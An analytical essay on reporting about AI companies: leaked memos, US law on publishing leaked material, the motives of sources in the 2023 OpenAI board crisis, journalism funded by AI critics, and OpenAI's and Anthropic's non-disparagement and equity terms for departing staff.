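Other reporters found explanations that were not in the chats. Albergotti (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nolan (2026) traced the events in *The week that changed AI* to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

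In its statement in the *Times* extract, Anthropic discusses its talks with the government and neither confirms nor disputes the chats. The Information reported that the White House lifted some of the controls on 26 June. The two sides had been meeting before the *Times* story appeared, so there is little reason to think the leak led to that decision.

### Memos that their authors expect to leak

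Chief executives who write to thousands of employees know that a reporter may soon read the message. Some respond by writing less, and others by writing partly for outsiders. Writing for outsiders resembles an authorised leak, except that the executive can rely on an employee to pass the message on.

On Monday 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, two weeks before, and had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). The Information and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the memo almost immediately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) used its own sources for the call for a "surge" of effort, and credited The Information for the news that work on advertising and AI agents would slow.

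Parts of the memo suited outside readers well. Altman promised that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week and beat Gemini, according to The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI Competitors’ Gains*. Investors and customers worried about Google would have welcomed this. The press had also quoted an earlier memo from November, in which Altman told staff to expect a rough period, so he had good reason to expect this one to leak too.

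Fortune (2025) reported that eight days after the memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed it on stage and promised exciting releases soon. This is weak evidence of a plan, because Lightcap could hardly avoid the subject once the memo was public, and a good executive would try to make it sound encouraging.

Other parts of the memo were awkward for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) quotes Altman's admission that ChatGPT was at "a critical time", and the delay to advertising postponed a new source of revenue. The memo also had an obvious internal purpose. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), research chief Mark Chen said that OpenAI's leaders had made the same declaration before to get staff to drop lower-priority work. Chen had an interest in making the alarm sound routine,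 but managers at many companies do use such declarations.

Altman probably expected the memo to leak and may have chosen some of his words accordingly, but there is no public evidence that he wanted or arranged the leak. In his memo about the Pentagon, by contrast, Amodei told staff that he wanted to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman's account, and then called those employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He is unlikely to have written that if he expected them to read it.

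When a memo may have been written for outsiders as well as staff, its instructions are usually more reliable than its boasts. Altman could not easily tell teams to delay advertising while wanting them to carry on, because they would have obeyed, whereas promising a better model committed him to much less.

### What US law allows newsrooms to publish

The leading American case on publishing material that someone else obtained illegally is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2001. During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two union officials. One of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members' homes. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law forbade anyone to disclose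 such a recording if they had reason to know it was illegal.

The Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. The majority relied on three facts: Vopper had played no part in the illegal recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a matter of public importance. The same reasoning would help a newspaper that received an AI company's safety rules from an employee who had no right to copy them.

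This protection would not cover a reporter who broke into a company's computers, and the Court did not decide how far a reporter may go in encouraging a source to take documents. It also does not protect the employee, whom the company can still sue for breaking an NDA. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow. They gave weight to the threat of violence on the tape, and most leaked company memos contain no such threat.

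The Court also expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects the disclosure of trade secrets, the question most relevant to AI companies. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who discloses a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a person with a duty to keep it confidential. As worded, the Act could apply to a journalist.

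Courts have been reluctant to stop publication in advance, but they have not ruled it out. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane, who ran a website about Ford, from posting the carmaker's internal documents. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* that an injunction against publishing a trade secret did not necessarily violate the First Amendment. That case concerned computer code for unlocking DVDs, which the court considered technical information of little public concern.

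Meta would therefore have had a weak case against Reuters over rules about chatbots and children, but an AI company would have a much stronger case against a website that published its source code or the details of a new training method. A newsroom that wants to report a danger in an unreleased model can reduce its legal risk by describing the test the model failed and leaving out how the company built the model.

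## Rivalries and the motives of sources

Many of the people who know most about what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 now own shares in it or run a competitor, and several have testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. A reporter who refused to use sources with a stake in the story would therefore have almost no one to interview.

### How a motive affects a claim

An insider's motive affects which facts they pass on or leave out more than it affects whether their claims are true. A vengeful former employee can still hand over a genuine email, and a conscientious one can misremember a meeting.

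| Interest | Likely to pass on | Likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Dangers and broken safety promises | Steps the company took to fix them |
| Grievance | The boss's worst moments | The source's own part in the quarrel |
| A new employer | Failures at the old company | Similar failures at the new one |
| Equity | Good news, especially before a share sale | Problems that would lower the price |
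| A lawsuit | Documents that help one side | Documents that help the other |
| A policy goal | Incidents that a proposed law would prevent | Incidents that it would not |
| Standing with colleagues | Whatever the group already believes | Doubts the source voiced in private |

These interests can conflict. A former engineer who resents OpenAI but still owns its shares will lose money if a story seriously damages the company.

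In the illustrative calculation used earlier, a claim's chance of being true rose from 30% to 63% when the source was four times as likely to make it if it was true as if it was false. If a grudge lowers that ratio to two, the chance rises only to 46%. If the ratio is eight because the claim embarrasses the source, the chance rises to 77%. A grudge makes a source's unsupported word weaker evidence, but it makes little difference to an email that the newsroom has authenticated.

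A critic's selection of examples is harder to correct for. Suppose one executive makes 2,000 statements to colleagues in a year, 20 of them misleading, and another makes the same number, 200 of them misleading. A critic who collects 20 examples may have found all of the first executive's misleading statements or a tenth of the second's. Even if every example is genuine, a reader can't tell from them which executive the critic is describing. To find out, the reporter needs to talk to people the critic didn't choose.

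### The memos against Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman as evidence for OpenAI's board. He sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He accused Altman on its first page of lying and of setting executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he included screenshots, mostly from Murati, to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear.

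Some of the material had passed through several people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him. Sutskever suggested colleagues whom the directors might want to question, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so.

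It is also unclear who started the process. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) describes Sutskever's trial testimony that he gathered evidence for the board for about a year. In his deposition seven months earlier, he said the directors had asked him to collect screenshots after they had already discussed the subject. Both accounts can be true, but the trial testimony makes him look more like the organiser of a campaign than the deposition does.

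In September 2022, before the crisis, Murati wrote a list of complaints that she apparently shared with Altman, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She objected to "constant panic" over projects and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She testified that her criticisms were entirely about management. The early date makes it less likely that she invented them in 2023 to get his job.

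### A contest for the press

Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November 2023. The next day, the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors then said very little, on legal advice. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that Toner declined to comment when he emailed her that weekend. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive.

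After OpenAI's board fired Altman, Brockman resigned and announced that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", O'Brien (2023) reported the following day in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There’s been an evil coup". This testimony is only second-hand evidence of what the two men said.

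By Saturday morning reporters had an internal memo in which Lightcap told staff that the cause of Altman's firing was a "breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance. That afternoon they learned that investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. Brief items published alongside The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* record both developments. The memo helped Altman because readers could easily have taken the board's vague accusation to mean fraud. The leak may have been authorised, but any employee who received the memo could have forwarded it.

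That night, sources told Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, that Altman's push for profit and speed had clashed with the more cautious nonprofit side of OpenAI. One source called the firing a "coup" and another called it the right move, according to posts reproduced by the technology blogger Gruber (2023). Swisher also reported that the directors found Altman manipulative and headstrong, and commented that this sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive.

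Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, a hostile article on a blog critical of the technology industry, accuses Swisher of acting as a conduit for Altman. Swisher has written that she has known and liked him since 2005. She called the board "incompetent" on CNN and urged its members to resign, which went well beyond reporting. But the charge is a little unfair to her first posts. On the first night she reported the complaint about manipulation, which turned out to be central to the board's case, though she gave it too little weight.

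More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter was poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because few of them can have known what the board knew. Sutskever testified that he showed the memo to nobody else at OpenAI, except possibly Murati, before sending it to the directors. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. According to Disconnect, *The Washington Post* found that his departure endangered a deal that would let them sell shares, and that some felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

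Murati was the first to sign the letter. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting on Sunday evening, in which she told him how her talks with the board were going. At one point she wrote, "Directionally very bad." She appeared from her public posts to support Altman, but her complaints had helped persuade the directors to fire him.

Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn’t realize that she was the wind". Toner was criticizing someone who had left her to take the blame. A more sympathetic explanation is that Murati thought Altman managed badly but that losing him would break up the company. In a text to Nadella, she worried about losing researchers to Musk and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

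Sutskever gave a similar reason for his own reversal. Fortune reported from the trial that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He also had about $4 billion in vested shares, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. His conduct doesn't show whether that is true, because he had reason to sign whether he wanted to save the company or his shares. But he held those shares when he voted to fire Altman, so money cannot explain everything he did.

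### Two explanations of the firing

Readers that weekend mostly heard about a struggle between caution and speed. Gruber described a "deep philosophical fissure" inside OpenAI, which was a reasonable guess from what reporters knew. Swisher's first posts had described a very similar conflict, but according to Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*, she told CNN a week later that speed against safety was "a false dichotomy".

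Later accounts concentrated on Altman's honesty. The day after his return, *The Washington Post* reported that the board had been concerned about "subtle manipulation" and about his attempts to remove checks on his power. In May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman always had an innocuous explanation when directors raised a concern, according to Fortune. She also accused him of concealing his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund and of misinforming the board about safety processes. At the 2026 trial, she also cited his resistance to the board's oversight.

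The two accounts overlap. Some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety, and people who expect to build an extremely powerful technology have an unusual reason to care whether their leader tells the truth. Karen Hao reported that Sutskever said in 2023 that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). To Sutskever, at least, Altman's character was therefore a safety concern.

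Altman's defenders have a good argument about how the board behaved. In their letter, the employees complained mainly about the process, which they said had jeopardised OpenAI's work. Even Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience. Toner defends the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had known in advance. His return within days of the firing supports her claim, but it also suggests that the directors should have prepared an explanation for the staff and the press. In Keach Hagey's account, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

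OpenAI's lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to suggest another motive. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation, and about the foundation's link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection. These links prove very little, because the field is so small that almost any two people in it could be connected in a similar way. The merger talks with Anthropic are a stronger reason to ask about Toner's sympathies, but they came after the firing, so they can't show why she voted for it.

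The evidence published since 2023 supports the directors' stated reasons better than it does the story of a baseless coup. It also supports much of the criticism of how they acted.

### Notes by a future competitor

*The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, quotes one of his conclusions: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei now runs Anthropic, which gains when customers, recruits or investors lose confidence in Altman.

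However, Amodei wrote the notes before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have written them to help it. His private opinion of Altman may still have come partly from a dispute over power. Sutskever's memo describes Amodei as wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those conditions were unfair, and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

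Anthropic's interests are more relevant to why the notes were published than to what they contain. The source, who may not have been Amodei, gave the magazine one participant's account of old arguments at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were fierce competitors. Altman's notes from the same meetings, if he kept any, might differ greatly.

Some of the notes concern facts that others can check. Amodei wanted OpenAI's charter to include a promise to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. Anyone with access to the contract could check this, whatever Amodei felt about Altman. His remark that Altman is the problem is an opinion, and a reader has more reason to discount it.

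Semafor points out that Sutskever, like Amodei, later left to found an AI company, and Murati has done the same. Their rivalry with Altman may be a result of their distrust of him, rather than evidence of a conspiracy or a shared motive to criticise him. People who distrusted Altman had a good reason to leave OpenAI, and people with their skills could easily raise the money to start a company.

### What the reporters could not establish

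Farrow and Marantz looked for one decisive revelation in Sutskever's memos and found none. Marantz told WNYC Studios that the case against Altman was an accumulation of small episodes, and Farrow said he had never worked on a story quite like it. Such a case is hard to prove or rebut, because Altman can offer an innocent explanation for each episode while his critics point to the pattern.

Some episodes were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman had presented himself as a champion table-tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking. Nobody can now establish whether he was, and readers will interpret the story differently depending on whether they think he is a liar.

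A much graver allegation was that OpenAI's leaders once discussed a plan to sell AGI to the highest bidder among the world's governments. Farrow said that some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that the plan was one of many ideas considered for a time and that it never happened. Marantz recalled another defence, that they had talked about giving the technology away rather than selling it. It therefore seems well established that the discussion took place, but it is unclear how seriously anyone meant it.

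The reporters handled the uncorroborated rumours about Altman's private life well by telling readers that rivals were circulating such material. If they had dropped the subject, readers who came across the rumours elsewhere would not have known that anyone had looked into them.

Farrow leaned towards Altman's own explanation of his motives, that he wanted to please people, and did not think him especially Machiavellian. Most of the sources told Farrow they could not rely on what Altman said, but that fits either view.

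### A lawsuit as a reason to disclose

Musk's lawsuit gave both sides a reason to disclose private material. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, while Musk cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI himself and pushed for a merger with Tesla.

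OpenAI's lawyers had their own selection of texts and emails. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes messages that appeared to show Musk trying to poach OpenAI's staff while he was on its board. After he left, Shivon Zilis, a director and the mother of four of his children, apparently kept him informed of the board's decisions. If OpenAI had not agreed to this, she was leaking to someone who would later compete with the company.

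In texts that OpenAI's side put in evidence, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also competes with OpenAI, told Musk in December 2024 that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of the lawsuit. Two months later, Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. These rivalries don't make Sutskever's memo less genuine, but they show why a reporter should ask who wanted a document made public, even when it comes out through a court.

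In a lawsuit, each side can produce messages that the other left out, whereas a newspaper that receives leaked messages from one side cannot compel anyone to hand over the rest. Even so, the two sides in a lawsuit may each withhold anything that embarrasses them both.

In September 2025, during the lawsuit, Musk also publicly amplified a claim that somebody had murdered a former OpenAI researcher. The San Francisco authorities had found that the researcher died by suicide, and Fortune (2025) called the murder theory baseless. A lawyer would have needed evidence to put that accusation to a jury.

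### What reporters stand to gain

Reporters compete for exclusives, and perhaps a few dozen people can supply the best ones about AI companies. A reporter who depends on three of them has a good reason to avoid a story that would make one stop answering. Even an honest reporter can favor a friendly source by believing them a little too readily, or by hearing their side first and treating everyone else's as a reply.

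Authorised leaks are the clearest form of this exchange. Suppose a company plans to announce a funding round on Tuesday. On Monday an executive gives the figure to one reporter, who agrees to attribute it to "a person familiar with the matter" and not to call competitors before publication. The reporter gets a scoop, and the company gets an article with its explanation near the top and no critics. The company can still decline to comment if the story goes badly.

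When a company authorises an executive to give a reporter a figure anonymously, the figure may be accurate, and readers learn it a day earlier. But attributing it to "a person familiar with the matter" misleads them, because it suggests the source took a risk when the executive was doing a job. "An executive authorised to discuss the plans" would be more honest and would protect the name just as well. Companies may refuse that wording, since much of the arrangement's value to them is that they don't appear to be the source. A promise not to call competitors is worse, because it prevents the reporter from checking the story with people who might object.

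If an unattributed story contains nothing the company would mind seeing published, the company may well have supplied it, but this rough test often fails. Loyal employees leak good news without permission, and executives sometimes authorise leaks of bad news to soften a later announcement or to damage a colleague.

### Coverage funded by critics of AI

Reporters can also have interests that come from whoever pays them. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the story's author had been funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays them. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and was mentioned in the story. Tani (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI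 coverage at top newsrooms* that NBC quietly added a disclosure.

Tarbell has also supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and The Information. Tarbell's other backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation OpenAI's lawyer had asked Sutskever about. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that a strict firewall separated funders from reporters and that Tarbell never directed coverage. He called it "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving, a former executive editor of *Time*, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions.

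People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. They would not say so on the record, even though the dispute was about openness. One unnamed media executive accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

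OpenAI's complaint had some merit. Readers of a story about a company's dispute with its critics would want to know that one of those critics helped pay the reporter, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start. But the complaint didn't show that the story was wrong, and OpenAI was well placed to correct any error about whether it had made the legal threats.

A firewall like the one Crosson describes can stop a donor from altering an article, but it doesn't affect what the donor chooses to fund. If a foundation worried about AI pays for several extra reporters to cover it, newspapers will publish more about AI's dangers even if nobody tells the reporters what angle to take. Tani found that fellows had written stories favourable to AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests the funding has little effect on individual articles. He still believed editors should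 think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. But a poor newsroom that turns them down may have nobody to cover AI, which would leave more of the coverage to companies' press offices.

### Remedies and where they fail

Reporters are usually advised to find sources from opposing camps. This works well when both camps will talk, because each tends to supply what the other leaves out. It failed in November 2023 because OpenAI's directors mostly would not talk. The best option for reporters was to say that the directors had not given their reasons, without treating their silence as an admission that they had none. Opposing camps can also share an interest. Almost everyone at OpenAI who held equity had a reason to want the company to survive, whatever they thought of Altman.

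Reporters can disclose a source's interest without naming the source. "A former OpenAI researcher who now works for a competitor" fits too many people to identify anyone, and it gives readers much more information than "a person familiar with the matter". Disclosing the interest without exposing the source is harder when the source belongs to a group as small as OpenAI's board. Readers may also dismiss a true claim because a competitor made it, so it helps to include independent evidence, such as a document from before the source changed jobs.

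Some newsrooms refuse to publish anonymous attacks on a person's character. This rule protects people from accusers they can't identify, and it would have kept a lot of gossip about Altman out of print. Applied strictly, it would also have excluded the report that directors found him manipulative, which was the most important thing Swisher learned that night. The rule also favours powerful people, because Brockman could praise Altman under his own name at no risk, while an employee who criticised him could lose their job.

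A better rule is to ask the source for a specific episode. A reporter can't check an insult such as "He is a liar", and Altman has nothing specific to answer, but the reporter can put "He told Murati that the lawyers had approved the model" to Altman, Murati and the lawyers. However, the details that make an episode checkable may also reveal who described it, and a frightened source may offer only the insult.

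## Confidentiality contracts and equity

An insider who is afraid to give details may have a lot of money at stake. AI companies can restrain employees through the contracts they sign when they join and when they leave, and through the rules for selling their shares.

### Joining, leaving and selling

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they know anything worth leaking. The agreement still applies after they leave, and it covers flattering as well as damaging information.

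When an employee leaves, the company may offer severance pay in exchange for signing a second contract. This contract usually contains a release, in which the employee gives up the right to sue, and often a non-disparagement clause. Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) reports that experts consider such terms pretty standard. An employee who refuses to sign loses the severance pay but keeps everything they have already earned.

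Shares in a private company give the employer more leverage, because the company decides who may sell in a tender offer. A person it excludes may be unable to turn a stake worth millions on paper into cash.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned." *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May, offered a reason former employees said so little. Kelsey Piper had seen an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

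After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality", which did not answer the question.

The next day Altman acknowledged the provision and apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019 and his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

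Piper's second report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox published the most important ones. They showed who had signed the terms.

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
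| Exit agreement | Strict non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers for the company holding staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Units vanished without a release within 60 days; OpenAI could cut a dismissed employee's vested stake to zero and choose who could sell in tender offers | Sam Altman |

Employees had much less time to decide than the 60-day condition suggests. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to get legal advice, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

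One former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. The company could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about the terms. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know, but chief executives sign many papers that lawyers write, so he may not have read them closely. Failing to do so would still be serious, since the papers governed most of his employees' pay. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter he signed stated the 60-day condition in plain language. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge.

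OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and some laws void such terms anyway.

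Altman said OpenAI was already changing its paperwork when the first story appeared. But its first apology came a day after that story and the release came with the second, so the leaks almost certainly made the company act faster and go further.

The promise did not rule out excluding critics from tender offers. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to never doing so, but a spokesperson would say only that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change.

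### Kokotajlo's refusal

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a user called simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

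Another reader asked what the percentage meant, and Kokotajlo explained that his family had $15 of other wealth for every $85 of equity. The equity was therefore worth at least 5.7 times everything else they owned. He didn't give its value in dollars.

Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, but he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still stopped him from revealing what he had learned there.

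Kokotajlo believed he had given up the money. A few weeks later, OpenAI said it had never taken vested equity from people who did not sign. His refusal may therefore have cost him much less than he expected, though he could not have known that when he made it.

### Does silence show that someone is bound?

When a non-disparagement contract forbids signers to mention it, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent former employee has no complaints or is not allowed to voice them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon after the Vox reports, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from the agreements.

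The post proposed a version of the warrant canary, a notice in which a company states that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If the company receives one, it removes the notice so that readers can infer what happened. Under the proposal, former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so, which would make the silence of the others more revealing. The post singled out people who had moved into AI policy and safety testing, because the public needs to know whether evaluators may criticise the companies they evaluate.

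Piper replied that the release was widespread and that most people had chosen not to announce it. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released only half of the signatories, the chance that six picked at random had all been released would be 1 in 64. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but Piper saw no reason for OpenAI to have favoured her contacts.

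One former employee reported saying nothing in public until OpenAI gave permission, because the company's email had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. Several others on the list said they had never signed it.

An ordinary former employee's silence is therefore weak evidence that a contract still binds them. A senior person's silence is slightly stronger evidence, because OpenAI did not release people with mutual agreements. Piper said Sutskever had one, and thought Anthropic's leaders probably did too.

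### The expected cost of speaking

Suppose an employee owns $5 million of equity and thinks there is a 5% chance of being identified and losing all of it for talking to a reporter. The expected cost is 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $250,000, not counting legal fees and career damage. A stake of that size is plausible at OpenAI, where stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

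The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which are invented here.

| Situation | Chance of losing the equity | Equity at risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |
| The employee has already sold $4 million of shares | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| The company takes the equity from only one in five of the sources it identifies | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |
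| Ten conversations, each with a separate 5% risk | 40% | $5 million | $2 million |

The calculation omits how much worse a ruinous loss feels than a small one. Economists often use a logarithm to model wealth, which assumes that losing a given share of it hurts equally however much a person has. If the $5 million is 85% of an employee's wealth, as in Kokotajlo's case, losing it leaves 15%. Under this assumption, a 5% risk of that loss is as bad as a certain loss of 1 − 0.15^0.05, or about 9%, of total wealth. That is roughly $530,000, more than twice the expected loss of $250,000.

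It also omits the benefits of speaking, such as a clear conscience or a safer product. The employee may not know the odds of being identified, which depend on how many colleagues had the same information. OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity, so the more realistic danger there is being excluded from a share sale. That might only delay the money until the company lists its shares, but the delay could still cost the employee a lot if the share price collapses in the meantime.

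### Terms at other companies

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that anyone who had signed such a clause was now free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns.

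In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish regretted that some non-disparagement agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could disclose them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that at least one had very clearly forbidden it. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Neel Nanda, a former employee, reported that Anthropic had released him from a "concealed" one, which supports Habryka's account. Another critic asked why Anthropic had not disclosed the practice when the OpenAI story broke.

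Anthropic has since committed in writing that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not preclude "raising safety concerns" or disclosing that the clause exists. The commitment is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic can change. The term is better than OpenAI's old one, but it covers only safety, so a former employee might still be unable to criticise Anthropic's treatment of its staff. It also doesn't free anybody to reveal confidential information.

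Much less is known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned a "way more normal" time-limited clause with Alphabet on soliciting (usually a ban on recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients). One person's contract is little evidence about thousands of others. Google and Meta have less power over vested shares because their staff can sell them on the stock market. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which used company-arranged share sales when it was private.

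### Tender offers and share listings

OpenAI's tender offers have grown much larger since the exit agreements became public. In the late 2024 offer, leaving the company could limit how much stock even a loyal employee could sell. Eligible current staff could each sell up to $10 million of shares, while former staff were guaranteed the chance to sell only $2 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Both groups got the same price, as the spokesperson had told Vox to expect.

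Augment, a firm that deals in private shares, reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, receiving around $2.25 billion together, a third of the total. According to press reports relayed by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, staff had to wait two years before they could take part, so many who had joined after ChatGPT's launch were selling for the first time.

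In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. In earlier sales, the buyers had been outside investors. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, also relays a report that Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy in a tender offer earlier that year, possibly because some expected a better price after the IPO.

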